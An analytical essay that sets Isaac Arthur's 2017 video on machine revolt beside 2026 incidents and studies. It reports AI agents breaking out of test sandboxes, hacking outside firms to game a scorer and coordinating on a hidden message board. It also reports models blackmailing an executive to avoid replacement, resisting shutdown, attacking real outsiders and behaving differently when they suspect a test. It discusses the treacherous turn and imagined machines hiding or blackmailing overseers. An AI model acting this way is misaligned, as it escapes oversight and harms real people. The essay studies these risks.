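# Isaac Arthur's "Machine Rebellion": a 2017 video essay on whether AI would revolt

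## The episode, its maker and its audience

Isaac Arthur released *Machine Rebellion* on 30 November 2017 as an episode of Science & Futurism with Isaac Arthur, a YouTube series about technology, space and the far future. It is a narrated essay in which Arthur, speaking over artwork and music, goes through machine revolts from films, television and novels and asks whether a real machine would have the motive and the means to revolt. The narration is a little over 5,000 words, or about half an hour, which is usual for the channel. An unsigned blog posted a copy of the captions in 2021 as *Machine rebellion*, but the copy breaks off in the closing lines.

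Arthur released *Androids* (2017), about machines that look and act human, eight weeks before "Machine Rebellion", and *Hive Minds* (2017), about linking many minds so that they act as one, a week after it. He refers to both in the narration. The October 2017 release of a sequel to *Blade Runner*, the 1982 film about artificial humans on the run, also influenced the timing. Arthur made the novel on which the original film was based, Philip K. Dick's *Do Androids Dream of Electric Sheep?*, the channel's book of the month, a slot sponsored by the audiobook seller Audible.

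Arthur earned a physics degree from Kent State University in 2001 and began graduate work in biophysics before serving in the US Army from 2003 to 2010. He releases an episode every Thursday, usually about how civilizations might live, travel and fight within the laws of known science. In 2023 the National Space Society, an American organisation that promotes space settlement, elected him its president. AI is one of many subjects he covers, and he approaches it as a physicist and a reader of science fiction. The credits for *Machine Rebellion* list sixteen script editors, but Arthur narrates in the first person and presents the opinions as his own.

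### The question, and why revolt stories are popular

According to the official description, the episode aims to sort out which fears about AI turning on humanity "might be valid and which might not be cause for alarm". Arthur concedes at the start that the only examples of machine revolt in 2017 came from fiction, so he works from film plots. He sets aside whatever is in the plot only because the film needs it, and considers whether the machine, or the people who built it, would really behave that way.

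A film is evidence of what its writers found frightening, and only indirectly evidence about machines. If Arthur can show that Skynet, the defence computer in the *Terminator* films, revolts in a way that makes no sense, he has ruled out only one route to disaster. Others remain possible, including any that are too undramatic to make a good film.

Before turning to cases, Arthur gives two reasons why the revolt story keeps coming back. One is human history. Probably every civilization has relied in part on the ultimatum "Do what I say or else", and the people threatened have sometimes rebelled. Some of those rebellions failed horribly, and some succeeded but replaced the old order with something nearly as bad, or worse. Arthur adds that the most common rebellion is a fairly peaceful one, in which children break away from their parents. Even that is an uncomfortable model when the children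 are a new kind of being and the parents are the human species. So when people imagine making something that can do complex human work, they also imagine it turning against them.

The other reason is that people know they would be strongly tempted to make smart machines if they could, and Arthur thought in 2017 that the technology was probably not far off. A machine revolt is easier to picture than most fictional catastrophes because people already want to take the first step.

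Temptation also explains, on Arthur's account, why the revolt in these stories is nearly always an accident. Audiences assume that no group of sane people would set out to exterminate humanity. They also assume that inventing an AI takes a fairly large and fairly sane group. A writer who wants a murderous machine has to get it past both assumptions, and Arthur lists the usual ways of doing so:

- The makers do not realise that the machine is sentient.
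- They know that it is sentient but not that it is malevolent.
- They know that it is malevolent and think they can control it, often in order to control other people.
- The machine is harmless to begin with and its makers are the malevolent ones, and they drive it mad. Arthur's example is "Robot", Tom Baker's first *Doctor Who* story.

Both reasons explain why the idea of a revolt comes so readily to mind, but neither shows that one is likely. The appeal to history also relies on a resemblance between people and machines that may not exist. Coerced people rebel because they get tired, fear pain and resent whoever gives the orders, and nothing guarantees that a machine would do the same. Arthur says later in *Machine rebellion* that a machine is likely to seek independence only if its makers give it something equivalent to biological motives. If he is right, the history of slave risings and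 revolutions helps explain why the stories are gripping but is little guide to what a machine would do. The point about temptation does not depend on machines resembling people. It requires only that building capable machines is attractive and that the builders can make mistakes.

### Why "machine" and not "AI"

Arthur calls the choice of title "an important distinction". He illustrates it with *Elysium*, a 2013 film in which a sophisticated computer system with no consciousness decides who counts as a citizen and treats people accordingly. Someone could turn the system against a large part of humanity by changing its definition of a citizen, even if it never became conscious, had no grievance and was not especially clever.

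Arthur uses the word "rebellion" broadly. A rebel ordinarily disobeys, but Arthur applies the word even to a supervisory system that expels people because someone has rewritten its rules. That system is obeying perfectly, and the event could instead be called a coup by whoever rewrote the rules. He also includes machines that protest peacefully or simply leave, and machines that side with oppressed people against their rulers.

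A term this broad arguably no longer refers to a single thing, and this makes the argument harder to follow. Arthur says that a lone machine of human or lesser intelligence is obviously no huge threat, but a little later he says that a rebellion could start with subhuman intelligence, "and possibly more easily". The two remarks are consistent only if the less intelligent machines are numerous or already control something important, as the *Elysium* system does. The advantage of the broad term is that it includes such systems. Someone who asks only whether an AI might come to hate us will overlook a machine that has no feelings about us but controls access to something we need.

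### Terms

In the episode, *machine rebellion* means any machine acting against the people it serves, whether or not it is conscious or intelligent. A *superintelligence* is an AI far more capable than any human at nearly all mental tasks. A *safeguard* is a measure that lets people prevent or stop a machine's harmful actions; the simplest is an off switch.

A *simulated test* is a false environment that people build to see how an AI behaves when it believes its actions are real. Engineers might give a program what looks like control of a bank's payments and watch what it does with the money. The method works only while the AI is deceived. An AI model has *evaluation awareness* when it recognises or suspects that it is being tested. Its good behaviour is then hard to interpret, because it may be trustworthy or may be behaving well for the examiners. An AI that cooperates while weak and turns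 on people once it is strong enough to win would pass every test it recognised. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, author of *Superintelligence* (2014), coined the term *treacherous turn* for this behaviour.

A *paperclip maximizer* is an imagined AI whose only final goal is to make paperclips, and which uses up everything else to do so. It doesn't hate people or want freedom. Arthur discusses it in *Machine Rebellion* and gave it its own episode in 2019. The usual explanation for its danger is *instrumental convergence*, the claim that very different final goals lead to the same intermediate ones, such as survival and gaining resources. A machine that makes paperclips and one that plants forests will both fall short of their goals if someone switches them off, and both can do more with extra energy and land. On this view, a machine could resist shutdown without valuing its own existence.

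*Reward hacking* is a more everyday fault. Developers train many AI systems by scoring what they do and reinforcing whatever scores well. A system that hacks its reward scores well without doing what its developers meant the score to measure. For instance, a program rewarded when its code passes a set of checks may learn to tamper with the checks.

### Audience response

There are no known independent reviews or forum threads about *Machine Rebellion*, and the episode's official page shows no view count or comments. The page does direct viewers to a Facebook group, a subreddit and an audio version on SoundCloud, where they could have discussed it. The blog that copied the captions in 2021 added no commentary, and its post received no comments. The National Space Society gave Arthur its Space Pioneer Award for mass-media education in 2020, but the award was for the channel as a whole and doesn't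 show how people received this episode.

A later episode on a related theme, *Machine Overlords & Post-Discontent Societies* (2021), did prompt a written response. *The Post-Discontent Society*, an essay by an admirer, restates and develops Arthur's ideas with full credit to the video, but it concerns a different argument from the one in *Machine Rebellion*.

### Arthur's later episodes on the subject

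Arthur returned to the relation between people and machines three times in the next few years. He co-wrote *Coexistence of Humans & AI* (February 2020) with Jerry Guern, one of the channel's editors. In their description, AI is "still limited to only the most simplistic computers and robots" but certain to grow smarter, and the question is whether humanity can survive its creations and learn to live with them. Coexistence is the subject of the 2020 episode, whereas in *Machine Rebellion* it comes up mainly as something a sensible machine would consider before starting a war. *After AI* followed in June 2020.

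*Machine Overlords & Post-Discontent Societies*, released in January 2021, is about a quieter kind of takeover. Guern coined the term "post-discontent society", according to *The Post-Discontent Society*. Arthur contrasts it with a post-scarcity society, in which machines supply everything people need. People in a post-discontent society are content because someone or something has deceived or brainwashed them, and they do not know what they have lost. The 2017 episode contains an early version of this idea, in which protective robots keep every human in a pod with pleasant simulations for safety's sake. Such a takeover would be harder to notice and stop than open war, because its victims would have no complaints.

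In 2025 Arthur released at least three episodes that bear on AI turning on people, including *The Fermi Paradox & Zombie AI* in April and *After the Singularity* in August. The Fermi paradox is the puzzle of why we see no sign of anyone else in such an old and large universe, and the April episode's subtitle is a question about whether rogue machines are hiding in the cosmos. The Lifeboat Foundation reposted the episode's details. *After the Singularity* is about a world reshaped by superintelligence. Arthur still counted human extinction among the possible outcomes, since in that world humanity "may ascend, adapt — or disappear".

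The October episode, *AI Alignment* (2025), comes closest to the subject of the 2017 video. Alignment is the work of getting AI systems to pursue what people actually want from them, and Arthur asks whether we can build an AI that truly serves humanity. The chapters run from the meaning of the term, through degrees of control over AI and approaches to alignment (the longest chapter, at about six minutes), to global politics. They deal with a stage when the builders still have choices to make, whereas much of the 2017 video imagines the reasoning of a machine that is already conscious and deciding what to do about us.

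In May 2026 Arthur released *Don't Panic*, which he describes as a calmer look at AI's risks, limits and real potential. He spends more than thirteen minutes on why everyone is panicking and nearly eight on the economic shock. He had already predicted that robots would replace white-collar workers before blue-collar ones, as the technology news site TechRepublic reported two weeks before *Machine Rebellion* appeared.

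It is hard to tell from this material whether Arthur has changed his mind about machine rebellion. His estimate of the technology certainly changed, from the simplistic computers and robots of the 2020 description to something that, by 2026, "is changing the world". His tone barely changed, and the promise of a calmer look would have suited the 2017 episode equally well. He neither retracts nor restates his 2017 argument in any of these descriptions. A few lines of publicity and a list of chapter titles are thin evidence of his considered view, but they suggest a change of emphasis, away from the machine's decision to revolt and towards how people build AI and what it does to their work.

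## Skynet: accidental awakening and the off switch

The best-known machine revolt in fiction is probably the one behind the *Terminator* films. Arthur sticks to the 1984 original and its 1991 sequel because later instalments changed the story. Skynet, a computer that runs American defences, learns and quickly becomes conscious. Its operators notice something is wrong and try to shut it off, so Skynet launches nuclear missiles at the Soviet Union, which fires back. Skynet wants this counterattack because it will hit the people trying to shut it off. Skynet also comes to see all of humanity as its enemy, though the films are vague about how quickly and why.

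Arthur doesn't mind any of this as storytelling. The revolt quickly explains why people are fighting robots across time, and he thinks the film is good. But it bothers him that nearly every story of this kind depends on an equally improbable premise, in which clever people make a dangerous mind without realising it and have no quick way to turn it off.

### The accident

These stories usually begin with a machine becoming conscious by accident. Arthur first objects that its builders are the last people likely to have such an accident. Anyone trying to design a human-level mind probably understands human minds fairly well, knows the stories about rebellious machines better than most people do, and tends to think things through in detail. He says the brilliant scientist who doesn't understand other people is just a stereotype. In *Machine rebellion*, he compares such a team missing a conscious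 machine it had created to Bigfoot walking around and shaking hands unnoticed at a convention of cryptozoologists, who search for animals that science doesn't recognise.

Arthur acknowledges a weakness in his comparison, which is that people at the convention might take Bigfoot for a visitor in a costume. Researchers might likewise dismiss signs of a mind because they suspect they are only seeing what they want to see. He thinks this is possible but a stretch.

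The comparison also assumes that the researchers know what they are looking for, which would be reasonable if they had written each of the machine's abilities into it by hand. Developers of current AI models instead use training to set a huge number of internal values, then run tests to find out what the model can do. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that a model is tested before release because "we don't yet know what it is capable of". A team can know every warning in science fiction, set out to build a capable model, and still be surprised by how capable it is. Arthur considers accidents in which people are mistaken about whether a machine is conscious or malevolent, but he leaves out mistakes about what it can do, which can happen without the machine awakening.

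### The escapes of 2026

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, disclosed an accident of this sort in July 2026. It had been giving several models a very hard test of hacking skill. The models were working as agents, meaning they carried out long tasks on a computer by themselves. They were not allowed to use the internet or communicate with one another. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how they did both, then broke into OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

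OpenAI let three outside researchers study the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted roughly 1,200 agents on an improvised message board, of which about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had impossible tasks and were trying to get a passing score anyway. They attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it. This was reward hacking on a very large scale. The agents expected the scorer to check how they had obtained their answers, but the version OpenAI was using did not, so the attack achieved nothing.

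The dates fit poorly with the Bigfoot comparison. An agent left the first note for other agents on 12 May. Later that month a team at OpenAI saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet. In early July the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. Security staff repaired it, which happened to wipe the message board, but the leaders handling the incident did not know the board existed. Testing resumed, and by 8 July the agents had built a new board. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had attacked it. OpenAI began stopping the test runs on 19 July but did not work out until the next day that its own models were the attackers.

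So people who knew the warnings as well as anyone did see the creature, but the news didn't reach the people who had to act on it. That is a much more ordinary way for an organisation to go wrong than the one Arthur imagines, in which researchers talk themselves out of what they have seen.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, then searched 141,006 of its own test runs and found that Claude had entered the real systems of three organisations during hacking exercises. Someone had left internet access open by mistake, so the models did not have to break out. Their instructions said they had no internet access, so they mostly treated the real systems they found as part of the exercise. The oldest of the three models involved carried on even after recognising that its target was real, while the newest stopped. Anthropic saw no evidence of a model pursuing a goal of its own, and it considers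 the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment. Anthropic is judging its own product, but the open internet connection does support its conclusion.

The earliest of these incidents dated from April, about three months before the review in late July. Until that review, neither Anthropic nor the firm that supplied the test environment had noticed them, and neither had the two victims Anthropic had managed to reach.

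### The switch and the missile

Arthur's other objection is that turning off a computer takes much less time than an intercontinental missile takes to arrive. He reasons that even a government that trusted its defence computer not to go mad would worry about a virus and fit a manual switch. He allows one second for the switch to work, or a minute if two people have to turn separate keys. A missile fired from the United States at the Soviet Union would take roughly half an hour to arrive, and the Soviet counterstrike would take more time to come back. Arthur concludes that the scenario shouldn't work, because Skynet would be off long before the counterstrike could save it.

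Launching missiles shouldn't save Skynet from being switched off, but it would still start a nuclear war. Nobody can recall a ballistic missile, and the Soviet Union would fire back whether or not Skynet was still running. To prevent the war, the operators have to switch Skynet off before it orders the launch, which it can do in a fraction of a second. If Skynet detects the attempt in advance, even a switch that takes one second is too slow. Arthur's timing argument shows that the launch is useless as self-defence, so a machine that wanted to live and reasoned well would not try it. A machine that reasoned badly, or did not care about surviving, could still kill a great many people.

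The two keys would be more useful on the launch itself. American missile crews have long needed two officers to turn their keys together before a missile can launch, and a computer that can only recommend a launch cannot start a war in a panic. The 1991 film mentions in a line of dialogue that the government removed human decisions from strategic defence before Skynet woke up. The plot depends more on that mistake, a deliberate policy choice, than on a missing off switch.

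An off switch is also no use until someone realises it needs pressing. Skynet's operators notice the trouble and act at once, whereas OpenAI's agents first reached the internet on 26 May, nearly eight weeks before the company began stopping the runs. Once people did act, they could stop the models. OpenAI locked away the one that had driven most of the attack. It had also paused another unreleased model after it escaped its isolated environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Skynet's missiles would reach their targets in about the same time. The company eventually wants severe problems to trigger automatic shutdowns.

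Operators may also face a machine that resists being turned off. In 2025 Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues found that some language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, resisted shutdown. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad accepts the finding but doubts that it tells us much about catastrophes. He points out that it comes from a single study of a single task, in which nothing harmful was at stake. Most of the resistance that persisted after the models were told to comply came from one model out of thirteen. Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated the resistance in three leading models by making the instructions clearer.

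Thorstad also questions instrumental convergence, the theory that leads people to expect resistance. It holds that staying switched on helps with almost any goal. But a machine may have several goals at once, and respect for what people want could be among them. A catastrophe would also ruin many of the goals a machine might have. To conclude that a machine would start a nuclear war to survive, we must also assume that it cares little about anything the war would destroy. Skynet fits this assumption because its writers gave it hardly any interest besides staying alive. Thorstad's argument doesn't rule out a real machine like that, but it does show that the usefulness of survival isn't enough to produce one.

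Arthur's insistence on a manual switch helps here because a program might keep running after an instruction to stop, but cutting its power will stop it unless it has copied itself somewhere else. Anthropic reports that none of the Claude models in the 2026 incidents did so.

### Why informed people leave safeguards out

Both of Arthur's objections rely on the claim that a group is less likely than one person to make a stupid error, which individuals do all the time. Skynet requires a whole group, with every reason to think about this exact danger, to leave out a long list of obvious and easy safeguards. Arthur thinks any one of them would have eliminated the problem.

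OpenAI is a fair test of this because it already had most of the safeguards it needed. It used software to check models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour on many training runs and most of its internal coding work, but not on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the current version of that software would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. In a later experiment, the instructions and controls that come with the public version of ChatGPT cut the models' tendency to break into infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. Anthropic also ran its tests without its usual safeguards, which it says would have blocked what happened.

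This supports Arthur's view that the safeguards were obvious, but it counts against his belief that an informed group would not leave them out. It also counts against his view that any single safeguard would be enough, since OpenAI did use an isolated environment and the agents got through it using previously unknown flaws.

Each omission had a sensible reason. The companies wanted to measure what the models could do without restraint, and the usual safeguards would have spoiled the measurement. They also trusted the isolation to hold. Safeguards also take time and money. After the incident, OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models and put its largest planned run on hold, at what it calls significant cost. A company with close rivals loses some of its lead during such a pause. Safeguards can also make the product worse. Thorstad argues that technical proposals for making AI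 accept shutdown carry a high "safety tax", meaning that the model does its job less well.

A builder who knows all the warnings may therefore refuse to pay for a safeguard that a competitor goes without. Neither company blames competition for its incidents, so saying that competition caused them would be a guess. Skynet's builders, however, would have had a stronger motive than any company to go without a safeguard. A government that fears a surprise attack wants to be able to respond within minutes, and waiting for people to decide uses some of that time. That makes the builders' mistake easier to believe than Arthur allows.

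The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce the risks, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce those rules since 2 August 2026. In September the Commission was investigating reports that thousands of OpenAI agents had taken control of a German website in May, according to *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (The Brussels Times, 2026). Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, cites Euronews reporting that the Commission demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic in October after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient. Its first round of requests covered, among other topics, whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

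*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg report that the Commission is preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could begin in December 2026 or slip to January. Fines can reach 3% of yearly sales. Publicly, the Commission has said only that it is assessing the companies' replies. The Act exempts research, and some lawyers think this exemption covers testing, the stage at which both companies had their accidents.

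### How far this is from Skynet

Arthur's case against the film's plot holds up well. Launching the missiles is a hopeless way for Skynet to save itself, and requiring a human to turn a launch key would have prevented the war. Nothing that happened in 2026 makes a sudden awakening more likely. The agents in that year's incidents did not need to be conscious to act as they did, and they were pursuing a test score rather than survival or revenge. They also did far less damage than a nuclear war would. OpenAI's agents took passwords and a limited amount of private data, and the worst of the Claude incidents exposed a database with several hundred rows of a company's records.

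The agents were also less united than Skynet, which, as Arthur notes, has no colleagues who might disagree about how far to go. Some of OpenAI's agents read the message board and refused to take part. "Clearly unethical. We won't," one reasoned. But Wijk and colleagues found that at the height of the attack, more than 90% of the agents active on the board quickly joined in.

People had time to stop those agents because nothing the agents did was both instant and irreversible. They would not have that time if a government gave similar agents control of nuclear weapons, as Skynet had, and let them launch without human approval.

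## The newly awakened machine: attack, hide or bargain

Arthur also objects to how Skynet itself behaves. The central argument of *Machine rebellion* is that a newly conscious machine that wants to survive has strong reasons not to attack. If people can think of obvious safeguards, a hyper-intelligent computer can too, and it has to allow for the ones it can't see. It should therefore hesitate even when its makers have been careless.

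### Reasons to hesitate

Arthur starts from Skynet as the films portray it, a machine that trusts no one and wants above all to live. He reasons that such a machine should be modestly paranoid, and that only a very stupid one would assume it knew everything about its position. Chess is a poor guide to real conflict because both players can see every piece. Even in chess, a player who announces checkmate in four moves assumes that the opponent won't hit them with the clock.

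He then asks viewers to imagine waking up as a machine with access to Wikipedia. Humans outnumber it seven billion to one. They became the dominant species after four billion years of evolution, they have committed genocide several times, and some of them were clever enough to build the machine. If it attacks and fails, they will show it no mercy. They also often talk about fates worse than death and have sometimes inflicted them, so the machine can't assume deletion is the worst they could do.

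If Arthur's machine finds that the security around it is weak, it wonders why such capable people would guard it so badly, and suspects that they want it to think it can escape. There may be a second, smarter layer of security to catch it if it gives itself away.

The situation could also be a simulated test. The makers built all of the machine's senses, so they know how to feed it false information. They have a motive because they are worried about what it might do. The machine's existence shows that they have computers powerful enough to fake a world. Control of a nuclear arsenal would look especially suspicious because it is so convenient.

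Arthur adds that an older alien intelligence might be watching, and might treat a machine that had exterminated its creators as a threat. The machine can see that nobody is grabbing all the resources in the universe. Either nobody is out there, or someone is and has chosen not to take them, in which case they could probably crush a newcomer. A biological species could tell them that its ancestors had committed the genocide, but an immortal machine couldn't use that excuse because it would have done the killing itself.

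Arthur's weakest premise is that immortality also lets the machine wait and gather information. A program does not age, but its owners can delete it, and AI companies now replace their models within months. A machine that expects someone to switch it off this afternoon can't wait. The inference from weak security is also doubtful, because security is often weak by mistake. A machine that had read about the open internet connection in Anthropic's 2026 tests would have good evidence that clever people make such mistakes.

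### The options

Arthur gives the machine three main options. It can attack and risk a fatal failure. It can "play possum", pretending not to be sentient while it learns more, which strengthens its position but gives people longer to notice the pretence. Or it can talk to people and try to persuade them to let it live and perhaps go free.

Arthur thinks a machine that wants to survive would be short-sighted to pick a fight that can end only in its own death or everyone else's. It could flee into exile, or invent something valuable and trade it for safety. For example, it could offer encrypted fusion reactor plans that delete themselves unless the machine keeps sending a code. It could study people closely enough to charm them into trusting it. Or it could hack its overseers and blackmail them, or bribe them with damaging information about their enemies. If one of these schemes failed, people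 would be less likely to destroy the machine than if it had attempted genocide.

Arthur considers the common rebuttal that living humans will always pose some threat, even if the chance is only one in a million, so the machine should logically kill them if doing so carries less risk. He replies that the machine can't know the risk of attacking is that low, because it doesn't know what defences people have or who else might respond.

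That is a good argument against attacking today, but it is less convincing over the very long periods that Arthur himself invokes. An immortal machine can afford to wait, but the longer it waits, the more likely it is that people will destroy it at some point. A one-in-a-thousand chance each year adds up to about 63% over a thousand years.

### A worked example

Arthur offers no figures, so those below are invented to show how his considerations fit together. Let victory be worth 1 to the machine, coexistence C and a failed attack L. An attack that succeeds with probability p is worth p + (1 − p)L on average. It is better than coexistence only if

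p > (C − L) / (1 − L)

Suppose the machine thinks there is a 20% chance that it is in a simulated test, where any attack fails, and a 90% chance of winning if the world is real. Its overall chance of success is 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%.

| Value of coexistence (C) | Value of a failed attack (L) | Chance of success needed | Does attack pay at 72%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0 | 60% | Yes |
| 0.6 | −1 | 80% | No |
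| 0.1 | −1 | 55% | Yes |

In the first row, the machine attacks because failure would only end its existence. In the second, it holds back because it fears something worse than deletion. In the third, it fears failure just as much but expects people to shut it down anyway, so it has little to gain from peace and attacking is again the better choice.

A machine that suspects it is being tested is therefore easier to deter when people offer it a decent peace. If it values coexistence at 0.6 and failure at −1, a 12% suspicion is enough to deter an attack. If it values coexistence at 0.1, the suspicion has to reach about 39%. Arthur concentrates on what the machine has to fear, but his conclusion depends just as much on what people will offer it and whether it believes them. Opening a dialogue makes sense only if the machine expects people to keep their side of a bargain.

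### Waiting is not loyalty

The example assumes the machine decides only once, but it can wait and decide again. Suppose that after some years of good behaviour it thinks the chance that it is being tested has fallen to 5% and its chance of winning has risen to 99%. It would then expect an attack to succeed 94% of the time, which is enough to justify attacking in every row of the table, even though its goals have not changed.

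Bostrom's treacherous turn is the main objection to Arthur's argument. Every reason Arthur gives for a machine to hesitate is also a reason for a hostile machine to wait. His second option, playing possum, is the first stage of a treacherous turn.

Arthur concedes that a charming machine might plan to betray people eventually, and that they might think of it as their most trusted friend "until the bombs and nerve gas fell". But he asks why it would bother to kill people who are already under its spell. He adds that the machine could never be sure the test was over. Its real makers might be waiting to see whether it would voluntarily give up the power to kill everyone, and an alien fleet might still turn up.

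His question is easy to answer if the machine wants something besides safety. People use land, energy and materials, and a machine with another use for these would gain by removing even those who adored it. The idea of a test that never ends is a better reply, since it applies however strong the machine becomes. People on LessWrong, a forum with a long-standing interest in AI risk, have debated at length whether this idea would restrain a superintelligence.

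### Would a superintelligence fear a test?

In *The Reverse Basilisk* (2022), Dunning K. imagines an AI that behaves well in a simulation so that people will let it out. Once released, it can't tell whether the new world is real or another simulation containing the first. Dunning K. suggests it should keep pretending forever and pursue its own aims only as far as it safely can. It would gain less that way, but over a much longer time.

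One critic replied that faking a world well enough to fool a superintelligence would take enormous intelligence. Anyone that clever could learn what a program would do by studying its design instead of running it in a fake world. The superintelligence would realise this and stop worrying. Others objected that checking a mind's intentions might be much harder than building a convincing simulation, so even very advanced makers might need tests.

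Another contributor pointed out that a deceptive AI could wait for a sign that its examiners couldn't fake. Paul Christiano and Evan Hubinger, two AI safety researchers, had suggested the factors of RSA-2048, an enormous number that nobody had factorised. An AI that behaved well until it saw the right factors would pass every test that people could then build. The last commenter reversed Arthur's argument about bait, arguing that an AI that found its own code to be a mess would conclude that its makers weren't clever enough to have faked the world around it.

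A later thread, *Alignment by default*, argued that even a slight fear of being tested would be enough to make an AI spare Earth. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the danger of superintelligence, had estimated that an AI enclosing the Sun in solar collectors would give up about one part in 2.2 billion of its energy if it left a gap for Earth's sunlight. The thread argued that an AI would surely put the chance of a test higher than that. It added that the AI should not lower its estimate however real the world looked, because the test would be meant to catch an AI that turned on people once it felt sure it was not being tested.

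The strongest reply was that a simulation could reward anything. Its creators might want to know whether an AI spares people, but they might equally be testing how efficiently it uses the planet or developing an opponent for a video game. Humanity is safe only if tests that reward sparing people are, taken together, more likely than tests that reward something fatal to them. The author answered that nobody can tell which group is more likely, and that this uncertainty is much better than near-certain extinction.

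Together, the two criticisms imply that fear of a test should work best on a machine of moderate ability that knows who made it. A superintelligence could guess what ordinary human testers want, but it would doubt that they could fool it. If it instead imagined examiners advanced enough to fool it, it would have little idea what they wanted. A machine of moderate ability is easier to stop anyway, and its fear may fade as it grows more capable.

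Habdank (2026), in *A testable framework for AI alignment*, proposes instilling the fear deliberately. AI systems would learn to believe that reality is a simulation run for human development, and that harming humanity makes whoever runs the simulation more likely to switch it off. Habdank takes the idea from research suggesting that people with psychopathic traits behave better if they believe in a God who sees everything, and presents it as a hypothesis to test experimentally. The approach would make good conduct depend on a belief that the AI might later reject. It also assumes that an AI will behave better if it thinks it is in a simulation, and experiments so far have given mixed results.

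### Blackmail in a fictional company

Anthropic's 2025 study *Agentic misalignment* put 16 language models in charge of email at fictional companies. In the best-known scenario, the model learned that an executive planned to replace it later that day and that he was having an affair. The researchers left blackmail as the only way to prevent the replacement, to see whether the model would resort to it. Claude Opus 4 did so in 96% of runs when it also had a goal that conflicted with the company's plans. When the threat of replacement was the only pressure, it blackmailed the executive in 86% of runs, while several other models hardly ever did.

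The researchers then told Claude Opus 4 to consider, before acting, whether it was in a test or in real use. Over 500 runs, it said the situation was real 21.4% of the time, said it was a test 64.8% of the time, and gave no verdict in the rest. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs it called real and 6.5% of those it called a test.

This fits Arthur's prediction that a machine will behave better when it suspects a test. A machine that can't be trusted outside tests would also show this pattern. The comparison is limited because the researchers did not choose which runs the model would take for real, so something else in its reasoning may have affected both that judgment and its behaviour. Anthropic also warns that a model's written reasoning may not reflect what drives its behaviour.

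The scenario resembles the last row of the table, in which peace offers the machine almost nothing. When the researchers removed both the threat and the conflict over goals, no model resorted to blackmail. Arthur expects an intelligent machine to find ethics and poetry as fascinating as mathematics, and perhaps to develop something like emotions. In other runs, though, learning a lot about ethics did not stop several models from resorting to blackmail after writing that it was unethical.

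Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on the original blackmail tests. Follow-up work has found agents misbehaving in less dramatic ways, such as altering records and hiding a code change.

### The UK AI Security Institute's incident

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had an accident in July 2026 while testing hacking skills. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes deliberately permissive conditions, with internet access on and some safety filters off. Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, was asked to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. In the most serious case, it tried to get harmful code into the software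 of someone unconnected to the exercise. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

During the incident, Mythos 5 had described the stranger as a simulated character. To find out whether this was an honest mistake, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues replayed the case without internet access in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). On a long task, a model works from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers added up to 16 pieces of information to this summary, suggesting or stating that the target was a real person outside the exercise. After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually said, if asked, that an attack would harm a real person and break the rules. But the attack rate did not fall, and even with all 16 additions the model continued its attack in every run. When the researchers also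 added an explicit instruction not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 runs.

Järviniemi and colleagues think this was motivated reasoning, in which Mythos 5 favoured whatever conclusion let it finish the task. When asked whether the target was real, it often gave poor reasons for saying no. One was that a proper exercise would never require an attack on an outsider, so the outsider must be part of the exercise. It also inferred that the exercise's designers had planted the project's apparent weaknesses, and took them as an invitation to attack. Arthur's machine, by contrast, holds back when it sees a convenient weakness because it suspects a trap.

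Both machines suspect that someone has arranged the world around them, but they differ about why. A machine that thinks people are testing its character has a reason to behave well, while one that thinks they are testing its hacking has a reason to hack and can tell itself that nobody will get hurt. The critics on LessWrong had likewise argued that a simulation would restrain a superintelligence only if the superintelligence thought the simulation rewarded restraint.

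The researchers also ran eight models through 100 invented hacking exercises and counted how often each tried to deliver harmful code to an outsider. Anthropic's Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs, but the rate fell to 1% for the later Claude Opus 5, 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and zero for Opus 5.5. Among OpenAI's models, the rate rose from zero for GPT-5.5 to 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32% for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-5.5's result is less reassuring than it looks, because the model mostly cited practical obstacles when it held back, whereas the newer Claude models mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside the rules.

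Those newer Claude models were also much more likely to suspect the exercise was a test of their conduct. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell whether Anthropic made its models more trustworthy or just better at recognising a test.

More tests of the same kind will not settle the matter, because researchers need to see what a model does when it does not suspect a test, and such cases are becoming harder to create. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* cites Anthropic's finding that an earlier model, Mythos Preview, privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts from its main set of behaviour tests. It did so most often in scenarios about resisting shutdown or working with little supervision, where a reliable result matters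 most.

Arthur's machine worries that it will never be able to tell a test from the real world. In 2026, however, examiners were struggling to build a test that a real machine could not recognise. GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated. It suspected simulation so often that Järviniemi and colleagues left it out of their main analysis of the replayed incident.

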